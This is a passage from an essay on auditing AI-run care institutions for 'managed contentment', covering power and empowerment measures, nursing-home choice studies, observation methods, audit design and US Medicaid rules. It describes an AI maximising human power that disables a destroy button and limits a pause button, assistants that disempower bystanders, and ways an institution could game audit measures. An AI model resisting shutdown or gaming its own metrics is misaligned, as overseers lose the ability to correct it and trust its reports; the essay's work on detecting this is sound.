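Longer menus can lower individual power when the calculation allows for people making mistakes. Suppose a person is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With six options, they get what they want about 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits of power. With forty, they get it 16% of the time and have 0.02 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer this person as many options as possible, whereas one that maximised individual power would offer about six.

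Adding up everyone's bits could hide a person who has none, so Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that protects those with the least power. If Owen and Ruth had 3 bits each, the simplest version of their formula would give the pair a score of 2. If Owen had 6 bits and Ruth had 0, the total would be the same but the score would fall to −0.02. In that version, if each started with 1 bit, no gain to Owen could make up for Ruth losing hers.

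### The model and the list of goals

Calculating Ruth's 20% chances requires a model of how her world works and what she would do if she had each goal. The caring institution would have by far the best data for building one, but it is also the party being audited. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could give an AI "convenient" but inaccurate models and lists of goals. A model that overestimated how easily Ruth could arrange a move would overstate her power. Comparing its predictions with her past behaviour might not reveal the error, because Ruth has never tried to arrange one.

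The list of goals is even easier to distort. Heitzig and Potham note that it may divide some goals into many more variations than others, which brings back the problem with counting breakfasts. Suppose the institution replaced Ruth's one certain goal, keeping her routine, with eight versions that differ only in when she swims. If she could be certain of reaching whichever one she chose, her power would rise from 0.36 bits to log2(8 + 7 × 0.04) ≈ 3.05 bits, slightly more than Owen's, although nothing in her life had improved.

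One remedy they suggest is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world, and a caring institution might model meals in great detail and towns hardly at all. Heitzig and Potham (2025) rejected single states as goals in an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, partly because the resulting list would work poorly as the model became more detailed. An auditor would probably do better with a fixed list written without the institution's involvement, though the score would still cover only the goals on that list.

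### Why the calculation leaves out what people want

The axioms treat all goals alike, so Owen would still have 3 bits if he didn't care about any of the eight goals he could reach. Sen's objection to counting options therefore applies here too.

Heitzig and Potham avoid using people's actual goals, citing researchers who argue that goals change, that observers cannot identify them from behaviour, and that predictions of them are unavoidably uncertain. An AI that acts on a wrong guess may prevent the person from getting what they really wanted. An AI that keeps many goals attainable doesn't have to guess, and needs no personal data about what each individual wants.

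Auditors have a further reason to leave a person's actual goals out of the measure. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI learns what a person wants and the sum in the formula is replaced with an average that gives likelier goals more weight. If the institution became certain that Ruth wants only her present routine, she would have the highest possible score, the same as Owen's, because she is sure to get everything the institution believes she wants. The compromise might make an assistant more useful, but it would make the measure much worse at detecting managed contentment.

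One compromise would be to weight goals by how much they matter to people in general, or to people living outside the institution. Moving house would then count for more than changing one's breakfast, whatever Ruth currently wants. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and the measure could still leave out most of a woman's ambitions if they were unusual.

### Options that depend on the AI's policy

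Heitzig and Potham calculate C on the assumption that the AI follows its current policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do. If the institution would help Owen move to the coast whenever he asked, his capability for that goal is 1, even if it could refuse him tomorrow and nobody could stop it. Individual power therefore counts options that exist only as long as the AI allows them, so a person can score high while being dominated.

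Suppose that, without the institution's help, Owen could keep his routine but attain none of his other seven goals. His power would then fall from 3 bits under the current policy to log2(1) = 0 bits, so all 3 bits depend on the institution choosing to keep helping him.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial safeguard: making the AI assume that it may one day stop working or become corrupted. This should discourage it from making people too dependent on it. But a small probability of failure barely changes Owen's score. If there were a 1% chance that help would end before he reached any of the seven goals, he would still have about 2.97 bits. The safeguard is more useful for protecting against an accidental breakdown than for testing whether anyone can restrain the institution.

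The 2025 version has a stricter calculation, in which the AI predicts people's actions by assuming they plan for the worst thing it could do without breaking its earlier commitments. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, since people can plan better when they know what it won't do. The AI still calculates people's power under its actual policy.

An auditor could apply the cautious assumption to the power score too. She would calculate Owen's power once under the current policy and again under the worst policy that nobody could prevent, then report both figures. The difference between them would show how much of his power depends on goodwill, which is what the security condition is about. If a court could force the institution to let him move, that option would count in both calculations. But the auditor would have to decide which commitments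 are binding, and she couldn't do that mathematically.

Security would be a greater concern if an AI used the measure as its objective. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, an AI trying to maximise people's power would disable the destroy button, because people would have less power if they lost the AI permanently. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. Provided the chance of the person destroying the AI was not negligible, the AI would leave the pause button enabled only if the chance of the person pressing it at each opportunity was below about one in eleven.

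### Assistants trained to empower people

Researchers have tested some of these ideas, mostly in simulations and with simpler measures. Heitzig and Potham have mainly worked out how an AI using their measure would behave in simplified situations. They have left tests with real people and practical ways to estimate the measure in large settings to later work.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test with real people. The researchers trained a programming assistant to complete code only as long as the next text was predictable to a language model, then leave the next decision to the programmer. Eighteen people each tried this assistant and a standard one for 15 minutes without knowing which was which.

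| | Trained to empower | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

In a separate test with a simulated programmer, the method nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems compared with a conventionally trained assistant. So an assistant can be more useful when it does less. But Ellis and colleagues measured people's preferences and use of suggestions, not how many goals participants could reach with either assistant. They also tested only competition-style programming problems.

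Their method also treats a predictable action as one the assistant may as well take, because such an action carries little information about the future. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending this to assistants that act automatically when they can predict what someone would do. This could be bad for Ruth, because almost everything she does is predictable. An institution that followed this rule could plan her entire week and count that as empowering her.

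Empowering one person can take power from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help a simulated user in small grids that also contained a bystander. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred and pursued the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. Others stood on the bystander's goal, or left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box because moving it would not help the user.

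Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to maximise the user's and bystander's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Unlike the simulated bystanders, real ones might complain or adapt. Still, an auditor who finds that Owen's power has risen should check whether Ruth's has fallen.

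It also matters whose empowerment an AI maximises. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in more complex environments than most earlier work had used. The agents gathered resources, altered their surroundings and, in the game Crafter, built a house. These results suggest that empowerment can be used beyond tiny grids, but they are not evidence that the agents would leave people with more power.

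*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support human agency. One test checks whether a model helps a simulated student think through a problem without giving away the answer. This assesses the assistant's reply, so it can't show whether a real student later becomes more capable.

For services already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a calculation from interaction logs. It requires a list of N goals, the proportion of occasions on which people attained the goal they were pursuing (p), and the average number of listed goals that came true, whether or not anyone was pursuing them (k). The chance of a goal coming true by accident is q = k/N, and the score is

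p × log2(p/q) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If there are eight goals, people attain the one they pursue 90% of the time, and 1.2 goals come true on average, the score is about 2.0 bits out of a possible 3. The score is a lower bound on how much an observer could learn about people's goals by watching what happens. It would be 0 if the same things happened whatever people wanted. The auditor must also check that p is higher than q, because a service that reliably gave people the wrong thing would score above zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the score only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for its own measurement would corrupt the measurement.

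The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to pursue each goal on the list, but Ruth has pursued only what the institution suggested. Somebody must also record what she was trying to do each time, and if the institution did this, it could record whatever happened as what she had wanted. Even an accurate log would show only that she gets what she asks for when the institution has suggested it, because she has never asked for anything else.

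## Behaviour that shows meaningful choice

An observer could also watch what Ruth and her neighbours do when an arrangement doesn't suit them, to look for meaningful choice. A choice is meaningful if the options differ in ways the person cares about, the person understands the choice, and it takes effect once they have made it.

### What an observer could record

Seven kinds of behaviour seem worth recording. Each has innocent explanations, so the table also lists a way to check.

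| What to record | What it may indicate | What else could explain it | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, and whether the institution honours them | The person can say no and have it count | Pain or low mood can cause refusals, and good offers can prevent them | Follow each refusal for a few weeks to see whether the offer comes back |
| Reversals of earlier decisions | Decisions stay open | Forgetfulness or a change in health | Ask what changed, and who raised it first |
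| Departures from the default | The person settles the matter, not the starting arrangement | The default suited hardly anyone | Change the default for a random group |
| Leaving and complaining | People have somewhere to go and someone to complain to | Bad care drives people out, and good care gives them little to complain about | Contact people who left, and check what complaints changed |
| Effort on self-chosen projects | The person has aims of their own | Reminders from staff, or a lack of anything else to do | Stop the reminders for a month |
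| Plans that surprise the institution's forecasts | The institution isn't setting the course | Poor forecasts, or confusion | Ask later whether the person stands by the plan |
| Diversity among people given the same care | The care leaves room for different lives | The institution assigned the differences | Find out who started each activity |

A count of refusals is of little use without a record of what followed. Suppose a man turns down an exercise class and the institution cancels his place. If it offers him the class again on each of the next four mornings, a little more warmly each time, he may give in on the fifth day. The log would list several refusals, all honoured, and one acceptance. Some persistence is good care, since a nurse who took one refusal of insulin as final would be negligent. But an observer should be suspicious if the institution is equally persistent about an optional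 activity such as choir.

Departures from the default are easier to interpret if different residents get different defaults. Suppose the institution enrols new residents in choir unless they object, and 85% are still going a month later. It enrols a second group, picked at random, in a walking club instead, and 20% of them end up in choir. If people had followed their own tastes, the two figures would have been about the same. The gap of 65 percentage points is an estimate of how much the default mattered. An auditor should get residents' agreement to such tests in advance, and use them only for things that residents can easily undo.

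Surprise can be measured in bits. If the institution gave a plan a probability of p, the plan's surprise is log2(1/p), which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 6.6 bits for one in a hundred. But people can be predictable without anyone controlling them, as a vegetarian is when she refuses steak, and a poor forecast would make everyone look independent. It would be more informative to compare two forecasts, one of what Ruth would do without the institution's suggestions and one of what she will do with them. If the two differ widely and she usually does what the second predicts, the suggestions are probably steering her.

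Diversity across a group can reveal restrictions that would not be visible in one person's life. If 200 people with varied backgrounds all end up with the same five hobbies, the care may be narrowing their lives. But an institution that tailors everything to the individual could produce 200 different lives that nobody chose. The observer should therefore count only the activities that residents began themselves, and use similar people living elsewhere as a comparison.

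Attendance and effort can depend heavily on encouragement. Behaviorist Book Club's *Design of living environments for nursing-home residents* summarises a 1975 experiment by McClannahan and colleagues, who set out puzzles and other activities in a nursing-home lounge. Gentle prompts from staff, such as an invitation to try a puzzle, tripled the use of the lounge. The researchers introduced, withdrew and then restored the prompts to see whether participation changed with them. An auditor could test Ruth's cataloguing of seed packets in the same way. If the institution stopped mentioning the packets for a month and she kept cataloguing them, the project would look more like her own.

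### Two floors of a nursing home

These indicators are useful only if behaviour changes when people get more control. Langer and Rodin (1976) reported the best-known test of this in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*. They suspected that many nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that some of the damage could be reversed.

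The home was in Hamden, Connecticut. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers chose two floors because their residents were similar, then randomly assigned a treatment to each floor. The fourth-floor group had 47 residents and the second-floor group had 44. The home's administrator called a meeting in the lounge of each floor.

On the fourth floor, the administrator stressed that residents were responsible for themselves. They could decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and it was up to them to say if they wanted something changed. Each could choose a plant to look after, and could see a film on either of two nights or skip it. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for making residents happy. Residents there also received plants, but the nurses would water them, and staff would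 tell each resident which night to see the film.

The researchers collected three kinds of evidence, starting a week before the meetings and finishing about three weeks after them:

| Evidence | Fourth floor | Second floor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report: average change in happiness | +0.34 | −0.15 |
| Self-report: control over one's life | No clear difference between floors | No clear difference between floors |
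| Nurses' ratings: residents who improved overall | 93% | 21% |
| Behaviour: film attendance | Higher | Lower |
| Behaviour: entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar | 10 of 47 | 1 of 44 |

Residents on the fourth floor became more active and seemed better to the nurses, but they did not clearly report having more control. More than a fifth of residents said they didn't understand what the researchers meant by control. Their behaviour may therefore have shown an effect that asking them directly did not.

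The happiness figures come from a single question, which the World Database of Happiness' *Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives as "How happy would you say you were in general?" Only 45 people answered it, about half of those on the two floors. The nurses' ratings were broader, and the nurses did not know what the researchers expected, but those on the second floor watered the plants, so they could see part of the treatment. Two nurses rated each resident, and their ratings correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7, which is fairly good agreement but leaves room for personal impressions.

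The behavioural results are harder to explain by politeness or a nurse's impressions. A similar count of film attendance a month before the meetings had found no difference between the floors. But the researchers organised the jelly-bean contest and the home put on the film, so taking part showed that residents were livelier, not that they were directing their own lives. Ruth, who never misses choir, might well have entered the contest too.

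The main difficulty is that everyone who got a given message lived on the same floor. Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that one floor might have been sunnier or cleaner, or had more diligent staff. Assigning the messages at random does little to solve this when there are only two floors. Even if the messages had no effect, there was a 50% chance that the message about responsibility would go to the floor whose residents were going to do better anyway. The usual significance tests treat the residents as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

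The floors were similar beforehand, which makes some of Hall's explanations less likely, because the effect of a sunnier floor would presumably have shown up the month before. But something else could have changed on one floor during those weeks, such as the arrival of a cheerful new nurse. A better experiment would use many floors or homes and test the parts of the treatment separately, since the fourth-floor residents were given, all at once, a speech, some choices and a plant to care for.

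### Fewer deaths, and a correction

Langer and Rodin published a follow-up in 1977. After eighteen months, nurses' ratings still favoured the fourth-floor group, and 7 of its 47 members (15%) had died, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) in the other group. The follow-up made the experiment famous. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) still described longer life as one of the experiment's results.

But the follow-up had an error in its death statistics. The original z-score, which measures how far a result is from what chance would typically produce, was 3.14. A correction reduced it to 1.73 and described the outcome as "only marginally significant". Green (2014), a psychologist, calculates that the corrected probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. He also ran a more common test on the raw counts, which gave 2.84, below the 3.84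 needed for significance.

The data do not support Hall's conclusion that there was no true effect on mortality. The difference in death rates was about 15 percentage points, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of the second floor to 32 points in favour of the fourth. This is consistent with a large benefit as well as with none, even before allowing for the study having only two floors. By Hall's count, other publications have cited the follow-up more than 900 times and the correction perhaps three times.

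The psychologist James Coyne goes further. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports his view that the experiment belongs with other flashy but flimsy research of its period, and that it had only 45 participants. In fact, 45 people answered the happiness question, but the death rates cover 91. His complaint about size is still fair, because a difference of six deaths is very little evidence for a claim about longevity.

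Later studies offer some support for the idea that choice is good for residents, but little for the behavioural findings. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message about choice and responsibility and got real opportunities to exercise control, while another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group reported more choice and, after adjustment for earlier scores, higher self-esteem and a greater sense of competence. These were all self-reports, so the study doesn't show whether residents behaved differently.

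A later study by Collins and O'Callaghan also used houseplants. According to Greenhouse Grower's *Study*, 18 residents of assisted-living communities took a two-hour class each week for four weeks, in which they chose plants and pots and learned to care for the plants. The class seemed to do them good, but it also gave them company, which might have helped on its own.

### What happened when added control ended

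In 1976, Richard Schulz published another experiment, which gave some residents of a retirement home control over visits from students and then took it away. The study had 40 residents in four groups, and the visits went on for about two months. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. The second only knew when to expect a visitor, the third received visits without warning, and the fourth received none. Schulz assigned individuals to the groups, whereas Langer and Rodin had assigned whole floors.

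People who controlled or could predict the visits did better than the other two groups, but those with control did no better than those who only knew when the student was coming. This weakens the case for using well-being or liveliness as evidence of control. Ruth's weeks are extremely predictable, so she might benefit as much from knowing that choir is on Tuesday as from having scheduled it herself.

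Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported in 1978 that, two to three and a half years after the experiment, the people who had benefited from the visits had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the others had stayed about the same. Each group had only about ten people, so a few illnesses could have made a large difference, and the size of the decline is uncertain. The finding still gives an auditor reason to be cautious about temporary trials. If she persuaded the institution to let Ruth plan her own weeks for two months and then allowed it to resume planning them, she might leave Ruth worse off than before.

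The fourth-floor residents in Connecticut do not seem to have suffered such a decline. One possible explanation is that nobody took away their plants or their choices, whereas the students' visits to Schulz's residents ended. Another is that the administrator had encouraged the Connecticut residents to see themselves as responsible for their lives in general, while Schulz's residents had controlled only the visits, which depended on the students turning up. If either explanation is right, an observer who sees more activity after a change in care should come back to check whether the change has lasted and whether residents can stop it from being withdrawn.

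### Recording the choices of people who cannot explain them

Behaviour matters most for people like the retired teacher with dementia, who can show what she wants more reliably than she can describe it. If a carer holds up two jumpers, she might reach for one, push one away or turn her head. Staff in services for people with severe intellectual disabilities often record choices in a similar way, offering two objects at a time and noting which one the person approaches. Someone who always takes the object on the right may simply be right-handed, so staff should swap the objects and offer them again.

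In Dementia Care Mapping, a widely used method for observing daily care, a trained observer records what residents are doing every five minutes and also notes things staff do that support or undermine them. Hoek and colleagues used structured observations of morning routines on Dutch wards to see whether staff left residents any choice. For each episode, an observer interested mainly in choice could record who proposed the activity, what alternatives were on offer, how the resident responded, what the staff member did next, and whether the resident got what she seemed to want.

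Two observers should record the same episodes independently, and the auditor should look closely at how they agreed. Simple percentages are misleading when the behaviour is rare. In this invented example, two observers watch 200 episodes and note whether the resident refused anything:

| | Second observer saw a refusal | Second observer saw none |
|---|---|---|
| First observer saw a refusal | 6 | 7 |
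| First observer saw none | 7 | 180 |

They agree on 186 of the 200 episodes, or 93%. But each of them recorded refusals in only 6.5% of episodes, so they would have agreed about 88% of the time even if they had recorded them at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is

(0.930 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.42.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so this kappa shows only moderate agreement, although 93% agreement would look excellent if reported alone. At least one observer saw a refusal in 20 episodes, but both saw one in only six of those. One observer may have counted a turned head as a refusal while the other thought the resident was looking at the window. The observers would need clearer rules and more practice before an auditor relied on their count.

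Recordings would let observers watch a doubtful moment again. *Resistances to naturalistic observation in a geriatric setting* (1979) describes research on two floors for disabled people in a home for the Jewish aged, each with one fixed camera that also recorded sound. Researchers could use the recordings to compare how often staff touched residents of different ages, sexes, appearances and social statuses. The article also discusses the ethical and methodological problems of filming people where they live. Under AI care, the institution would probably own the cameras, and a resident who knew this might refuse less often than she wanted to. Staff or machines might also offer more choices while somebody was watching.

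### A person who never refuses

An observer can work out how good the institution's predictions would have to be to explain why Ruth has never turned anything down. Suppose it made her 300 offers last year, and that she would have refused any that didn't suit her. If each offer had a 98% chance of suiting her, independently of the others, the probability of her accepting all 300 would be

0.98^300 ≈ 0.002, or about one in 400.

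If each offer had a 99.9% chance of suiting her, the probability that they all did would be about 74%. So if she accepts every offer, either the institution is almost never wrong about her or she accepts some things she doesn't want. She could be doing that out of good manners as easily as fear. For example, she might go to a dull lunch because one of the three women was looking forward to it.

The observer could judge whether the institution would honour a refusal from Ruth by looking at how it treats her neighbours when they refuse. This evidence is indirect but much better than none. The observer could also ask Ruth about the last offer she accepted but would rather have turned down. If Ruth can name one, the observer should find out why she accepted it.

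With Ruth's agreement, the auditor could also have her ask for something the institution hasn't suggested, such as a fortnight at the coast on her own. If the institution arranged it promptly and kept her place in the choir, that would be evidence that she has alternatives. If it instead offered her a better week at home, and kept offering until she dropped the request, that would be evidence that she lacks them, which ten years of accepted offers had not provided. A successful trip still would not show that Ruth decides how she lives, because the auditor would have given her the idea.

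### Fifty trivial choices and no important one

A man in care chooses his breakfast, his music, the colour of his lights and the order of his exercises. He makes about fifty choices a day, and the institution carries out every one. He has had no say in where he lives, who has access to his medical records or how his money is spent. Almost every indicator that relies on counting would make him look free, because he often refuses things and changes his mind, and he departs from the default at most meals.

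An observer should sort the choices of a person in care by importance before counting them, and report each area of his life separately. She could ask people outside the institution how much they would mind if somebody else made each decision for them. She should also ask the person in care, because outsiders may misjudge what matters to him. A retired cook, for example, might care more about breakfast than about his savings.

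A second check is whether a choice changes anything later. Choosing different music every day last month would probably have left a person's life this month the same, whereas choosing a different town would have given them different neighbours, a different doctor and different things to do. Choices with lasting effects are not always more important, but a person who has made none for several years is unlikely to be deciding how their life goes.

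Small choices are still worth recording. *Engaging Nursing Home Residents in Meaningful Activities* describes a model of quality of life in which having choices, especially meaningful ones, can strongly affect a person's sense of well-being. For the retired teacher, which jumper to wear may be one of the most meaningful choices she can still understand. The fourth-floor residents in Connecticut also had mostly small decisions to make, and they seem to have become more active.

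That result should also worry the auditor a little. If a plant and a choice of film night can make people livelier, an institution could provide both to everyone and still make all the large decisions itself. Its residents would be busier and perhaps happier, and an observer who recorded only their activity would greatly overestimate how much control they had gained.

### A person who leaves and comes back

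Suppose Owen leaves the institution's care, spends five months in a rented room in another town and then asks to return. His departure shows that he could leave, which Ruth's record doesn't show about her. His return is harder to interpret. He may have tried another life and preferred this one, as a customer of Nozick's original machine might after ten hours outside it. If so, his return would be some of the best evidence an auditor could get, because he knows both lives from experience.

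But he may have come back because he couldn't manage. If the institution had handled his money and appointments for fifteen years, he might have forgotten how to do it, or never learned. His friends might all still live in the institution. Other landlords and doctors might have gone out of business because nearly everyone now relies on AI care. Any of these would make it very hard to leave, even if he was formally free to go and the institution did nothing to stop him.

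The observer should find out what Owen took with him, because he would have had a much better chance of living elsewhere with his savings, his medical history and a way to contact his friends than with just a suitcase. She should also ask what would have persuaded him to stay away. His return looks like a preference if he says he missed the chess club, but if he says no doctor would see him, it is evidence that he lacked an alternative, whatever he now thinks of the care.

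How the institution treated him afterwards matters too. It might have given him his old room back and carried on as before, or given him a worse one and reminded him of the experience whenever he proposed something new. His neighbours would notice, and what they saw would affect their own decisions about leaving.

Departure and return figures for the whole institution would help the auditor. But if 40 people left last year and 38 returned within six months, the care may be excellent or life outside may have become nearly impossible. The two who stayed away could probably tell her more about which explanation is right than the 38 who returned, so she should try to find them. She should also look for people who asked about leaving but never went, because a record of departures doesn't include them.

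## How an audit could combine the measures and resist gaming

An auditor judging a whole institution needs a procedure that she can finish in a few months and that the institution can't easily prepare for. The measures described so far can each miss managed contentment, but for different reasons, so she should catch more of it by using several together.

Combining measures works only if their errors are independent. Suppose the auditor has three measures, and a bad result on each is three times as likely for someone in managed contentment as for anyone else. If she starts out thinking a person is as likely to be in managed contentment as not, three bad results raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if all three results come from the same log, the last two add nothing, and the probability is only 75%. Much of the work in designing the audit is therefore making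 sure the measures don't share a source.

### Choosing people and collecting the evidence

The auditor should draw names from a register that the institution doesn't control, such as public tax or health records. If the institution supplied the list and left off the people it had treated worst, a bigger sample wouldn't help. With a complete register, she doesn't need to visit everyone. If one resident in fifty had asked to move and been put off, a random sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. She should also include people who left in the past two years and, if any can still be found, a comparison group of people who have never lived under the institution's care.

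She then collects four kinds of evidence about each person:

1. Felt autonomy, from a questionnaire that scores satisfaction and frustration separately. This comes first because the later questions could change how free someone feels.
2. Decisions: who makes them in each important area of life, how the arrangement began, and how the person would take them back.
3. Options. With the resident's permission, a tester applies for things on a list that the institution didn't write, and notes what gets in the way.
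4. Behaviour, mainly refusals, requests that nobody suggested, and what the institution did about them.

Different people should collect each kind of measure and not compare notes until they have finished. The auditor should also write down beforehand which combinations of scores will lead to a visit, because a worrying result is easy to explain away after a pleasant afternoon with the person it concerns. For the retired teacher with dementia, the auditor would replace most of the questions with hours of observation.

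Security is mostly the same for everyone in the institution's care, so the auditor would investigate it once and report it separately.

### Scores for Ruth, Owen and Joan

Here are invented results for Ruth, Owen, and Joan, the neighbour who asked the institution to plan her weeks. The eight areas of life include housing, money, medical care and friendships.

| Measure | Ruth | Owen | Joan | What these scores would suggest by themselves |
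|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | All three are doing equally well |
| Autonomy satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | Ruth is the freest |
| Autonomy frustration, 1 to 5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | Owen needs a visit |
| Areas of life the person decides on, out of 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | Ruth and Joan are both managed |
| Areas knowingly handed over, out of 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Joan has delegated and Ruth hasn't |
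| Listed options the tester could arrange, out of 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | Ruth has few alternatives |
| Requests last year that nobody suggested | 0 | 9 | 2 | Owen is steering, the others are unclear |
| Of those, requests carried out | None made | 8 | 2 | Owen's and Joan's requests count |
| Verdict on all the evidence | Probable managed contentment | Self-directed flourishing, if security holds | Knowing delegation | |

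Ruth has fewer options than her neighbours because the institution handles her money and medical records under terms she has never seen, and the tester found that transferring both would take a year. Owen and Joan had each arranged theirs so that they could move within a month.

An auditor who relied on felt autonomy would have visited Owen and left Ruth alone. If she had counted only the decisions people make for themselves, she would have reported Joan's care as a failure. She should look into Ruth's care because Ruth has a near-perfect score for feeling free but, according to the record, has decided almost nothing. The monk's scores could look much the same, so the verdict on Ruth is only "probable" until somebody has talked to her.

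Averaging the measures would make things worse. If the auditor converts autonomy satisfaction, areas decided or handed over, and available options to percentages, Ruth scores 95, 13 and 38, an average of 48. If the institution then made all eight options available without telling her, her average would rise to 69, enough to pass many thresholds, but her life would not change. Setting a minimum for each measure avoids this.

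### Private interviews and a real offer

The auditor should hold the interviews somewhere the institution has no microphones, such as a public library or her car. She should also interview some people whose scores raised no concern. This keeps the institution from learning who had worrying scores, and it is the only way to estimate how many cases the scores missed.

Suppose 60 of the 200 people have scores that call for an interview, and the interviews confirm managed contentment in 35 of them. The auditor also interviews 40 of the other 140, chosen at random, and finds 2 more cases. That suggests about 7 among the 140, for a total of 42, or 21% of the sample. But 2 cases out of 40 are too few for a precise estimate, and the number among the 140 could plausibly be anything from 2 to about 24.

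In Ruth's interview, the auditor tells her about the predictions that shaped her weeks and repeats the questionnaire. Her autonomy satisfaction score falls from 4.8 to 4.5. She is a little annoyed about the lunches but doesn't mind about the choir.

A trial can show what people do when they have a real alternative. The auditor recruits 600 residents who agree to take part in a study of where people live, and randomly assigns them to three groups. The first gets nothing. The second gets accurate information about living elsewhere. The third gets the same information and a helper who finds flats, transfers records and pays for the move. The institution must also hold this group's old rooms for a year.

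| Group of 200 | Moved within a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Information | 5% |
| Information and help | 15% |

In these invented results, help added 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 16), so practical obstacles had apparently kept some people where they were. Information alone added 3 points, which could be due to chance.

The trial is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If 15% leave once somebody helps them, the institution should have to explain why they hadn't left before. If hardly anyone leaves, the care may be excellent, or people may no longer be able to imagine anything else. An enthusiastic helper could also talk people into moving, so the auditor should ask people a year after they move whether they would do it again. People should be able to keep the new arrangement when the study ends, because Schulz's retirement-home residents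 seem to have declined after the student visits stopped.

Suppose Ruth is in the third group. She looks at a flat by the sea and decides against it because she would miss the women she has lunch with. As far as anyone knows, it is the first thing she has ever turned down. That is some evidence that she prefers her present life to moving there. Then she asks whether the institution could leave her Thursdays empty. Neither the institution nor the auditor had suggested this, so the auditor should return in six months to find out what came of her request.

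### What American care rules require

People in the United States already have a legal right to much of what the auditor would look for if Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for their care at home or in small community settings. The federal government set out these rights in a rule issued in January 2014, which states must follow to get their costs reimbursed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid Home and Community-Based Settings Final Rule*.

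The current text of eCFR's *Home and Community-Based Services* requires a setting that "optimizes, but does not regiment" people's initiative, autonomy and independence in life choices, such as daily activities, physical surroundings and whom to spend time with. Other provisions match the conditions for a self-directed life fairly well, but most would leave a gap if an AI provided the care.

| Condition | What the rule requires | Gap under AI care |
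|---|---|---|
| Decision | The person leads the planning and chooses who takes part; whoever provides the care normally may not write the plan | The state can allow an exception where the only willing and qualified planner also provides care |
| Alternatives | The person chooses among settings, including some not meant specifically for disabled people, and the plan records what they considered | The choice of housing depends on what they can pay for room and board |
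| Security | In housing the provider owns or controls, protection from eviction like a tenant's; complaints without retaliation, decided by people with no earlier part in the matter | The state would have to be independent of the institution |

The exception for a sole provider matters most, because an AI system that ran all the care in a city could qualify to plan that care too. The state would then have to separate planning from provision within the organisation and give people another way to settle disputes, but it is hard to say what separation would mean inside a single AI system.

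In homes that a provider owns or controls, residents must also have lockable doors, a choice of roommate, control over their own schedules, and access to food and visitors at any time. A provider that wants to restrict any of these must record a specific need, the gentler methods that failed, a date for reviewing the restriction, and the person's informed consent. If the retired teacher's carers locked the kitchen at night, they would have to show what they had tried first. These rules would help someone in Ruth's position less, because nobody has needed to restrict her.

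The rule leaves much of the checking to the states. Some write their own instructions for providers. Rhode Island BHDDH's *HCBS Final Rule Guidance for Implementation* (2024), for example, covers autonomy and choice. From July 2027 at the earliest, states will have to show that they reassess at least 90% of long-enrolled people every year and review their care plans. Federal officials presume that some settings are institutions, such as those that isolate residents from the wider community, and apply "heightened scrutiny" before accepting that they are not. Anyone, including the state, may submit evidence.

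An inspector can see whether a door has a lock and whether a resident has signed a plan, but the rule gives her no scale for judging whether a home optimises anyone's autonomy. The 90% target measures whether reviews happen, not whether people gain any say from them. If a plan lists three alternative homes, the resident may have visited all three, or someone may only have entered the names. An inspector could find out by asking the resident to describe the homes.

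The rule also excludes nursing homes from its definition of a community setting, so it would not have protected most of the residents in the care-home studies.

### Testing the AI's conduct

An auditor can test an AI system thousands of times without disturbing anyone. *HumanAgencyBench* does this for chatbots by scoring their replies to simulated users on six behaviours. It tested 25 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

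| Behaviour | What earns a good score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in what the user wrote | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who has asked the AI to make it | 39.2% |
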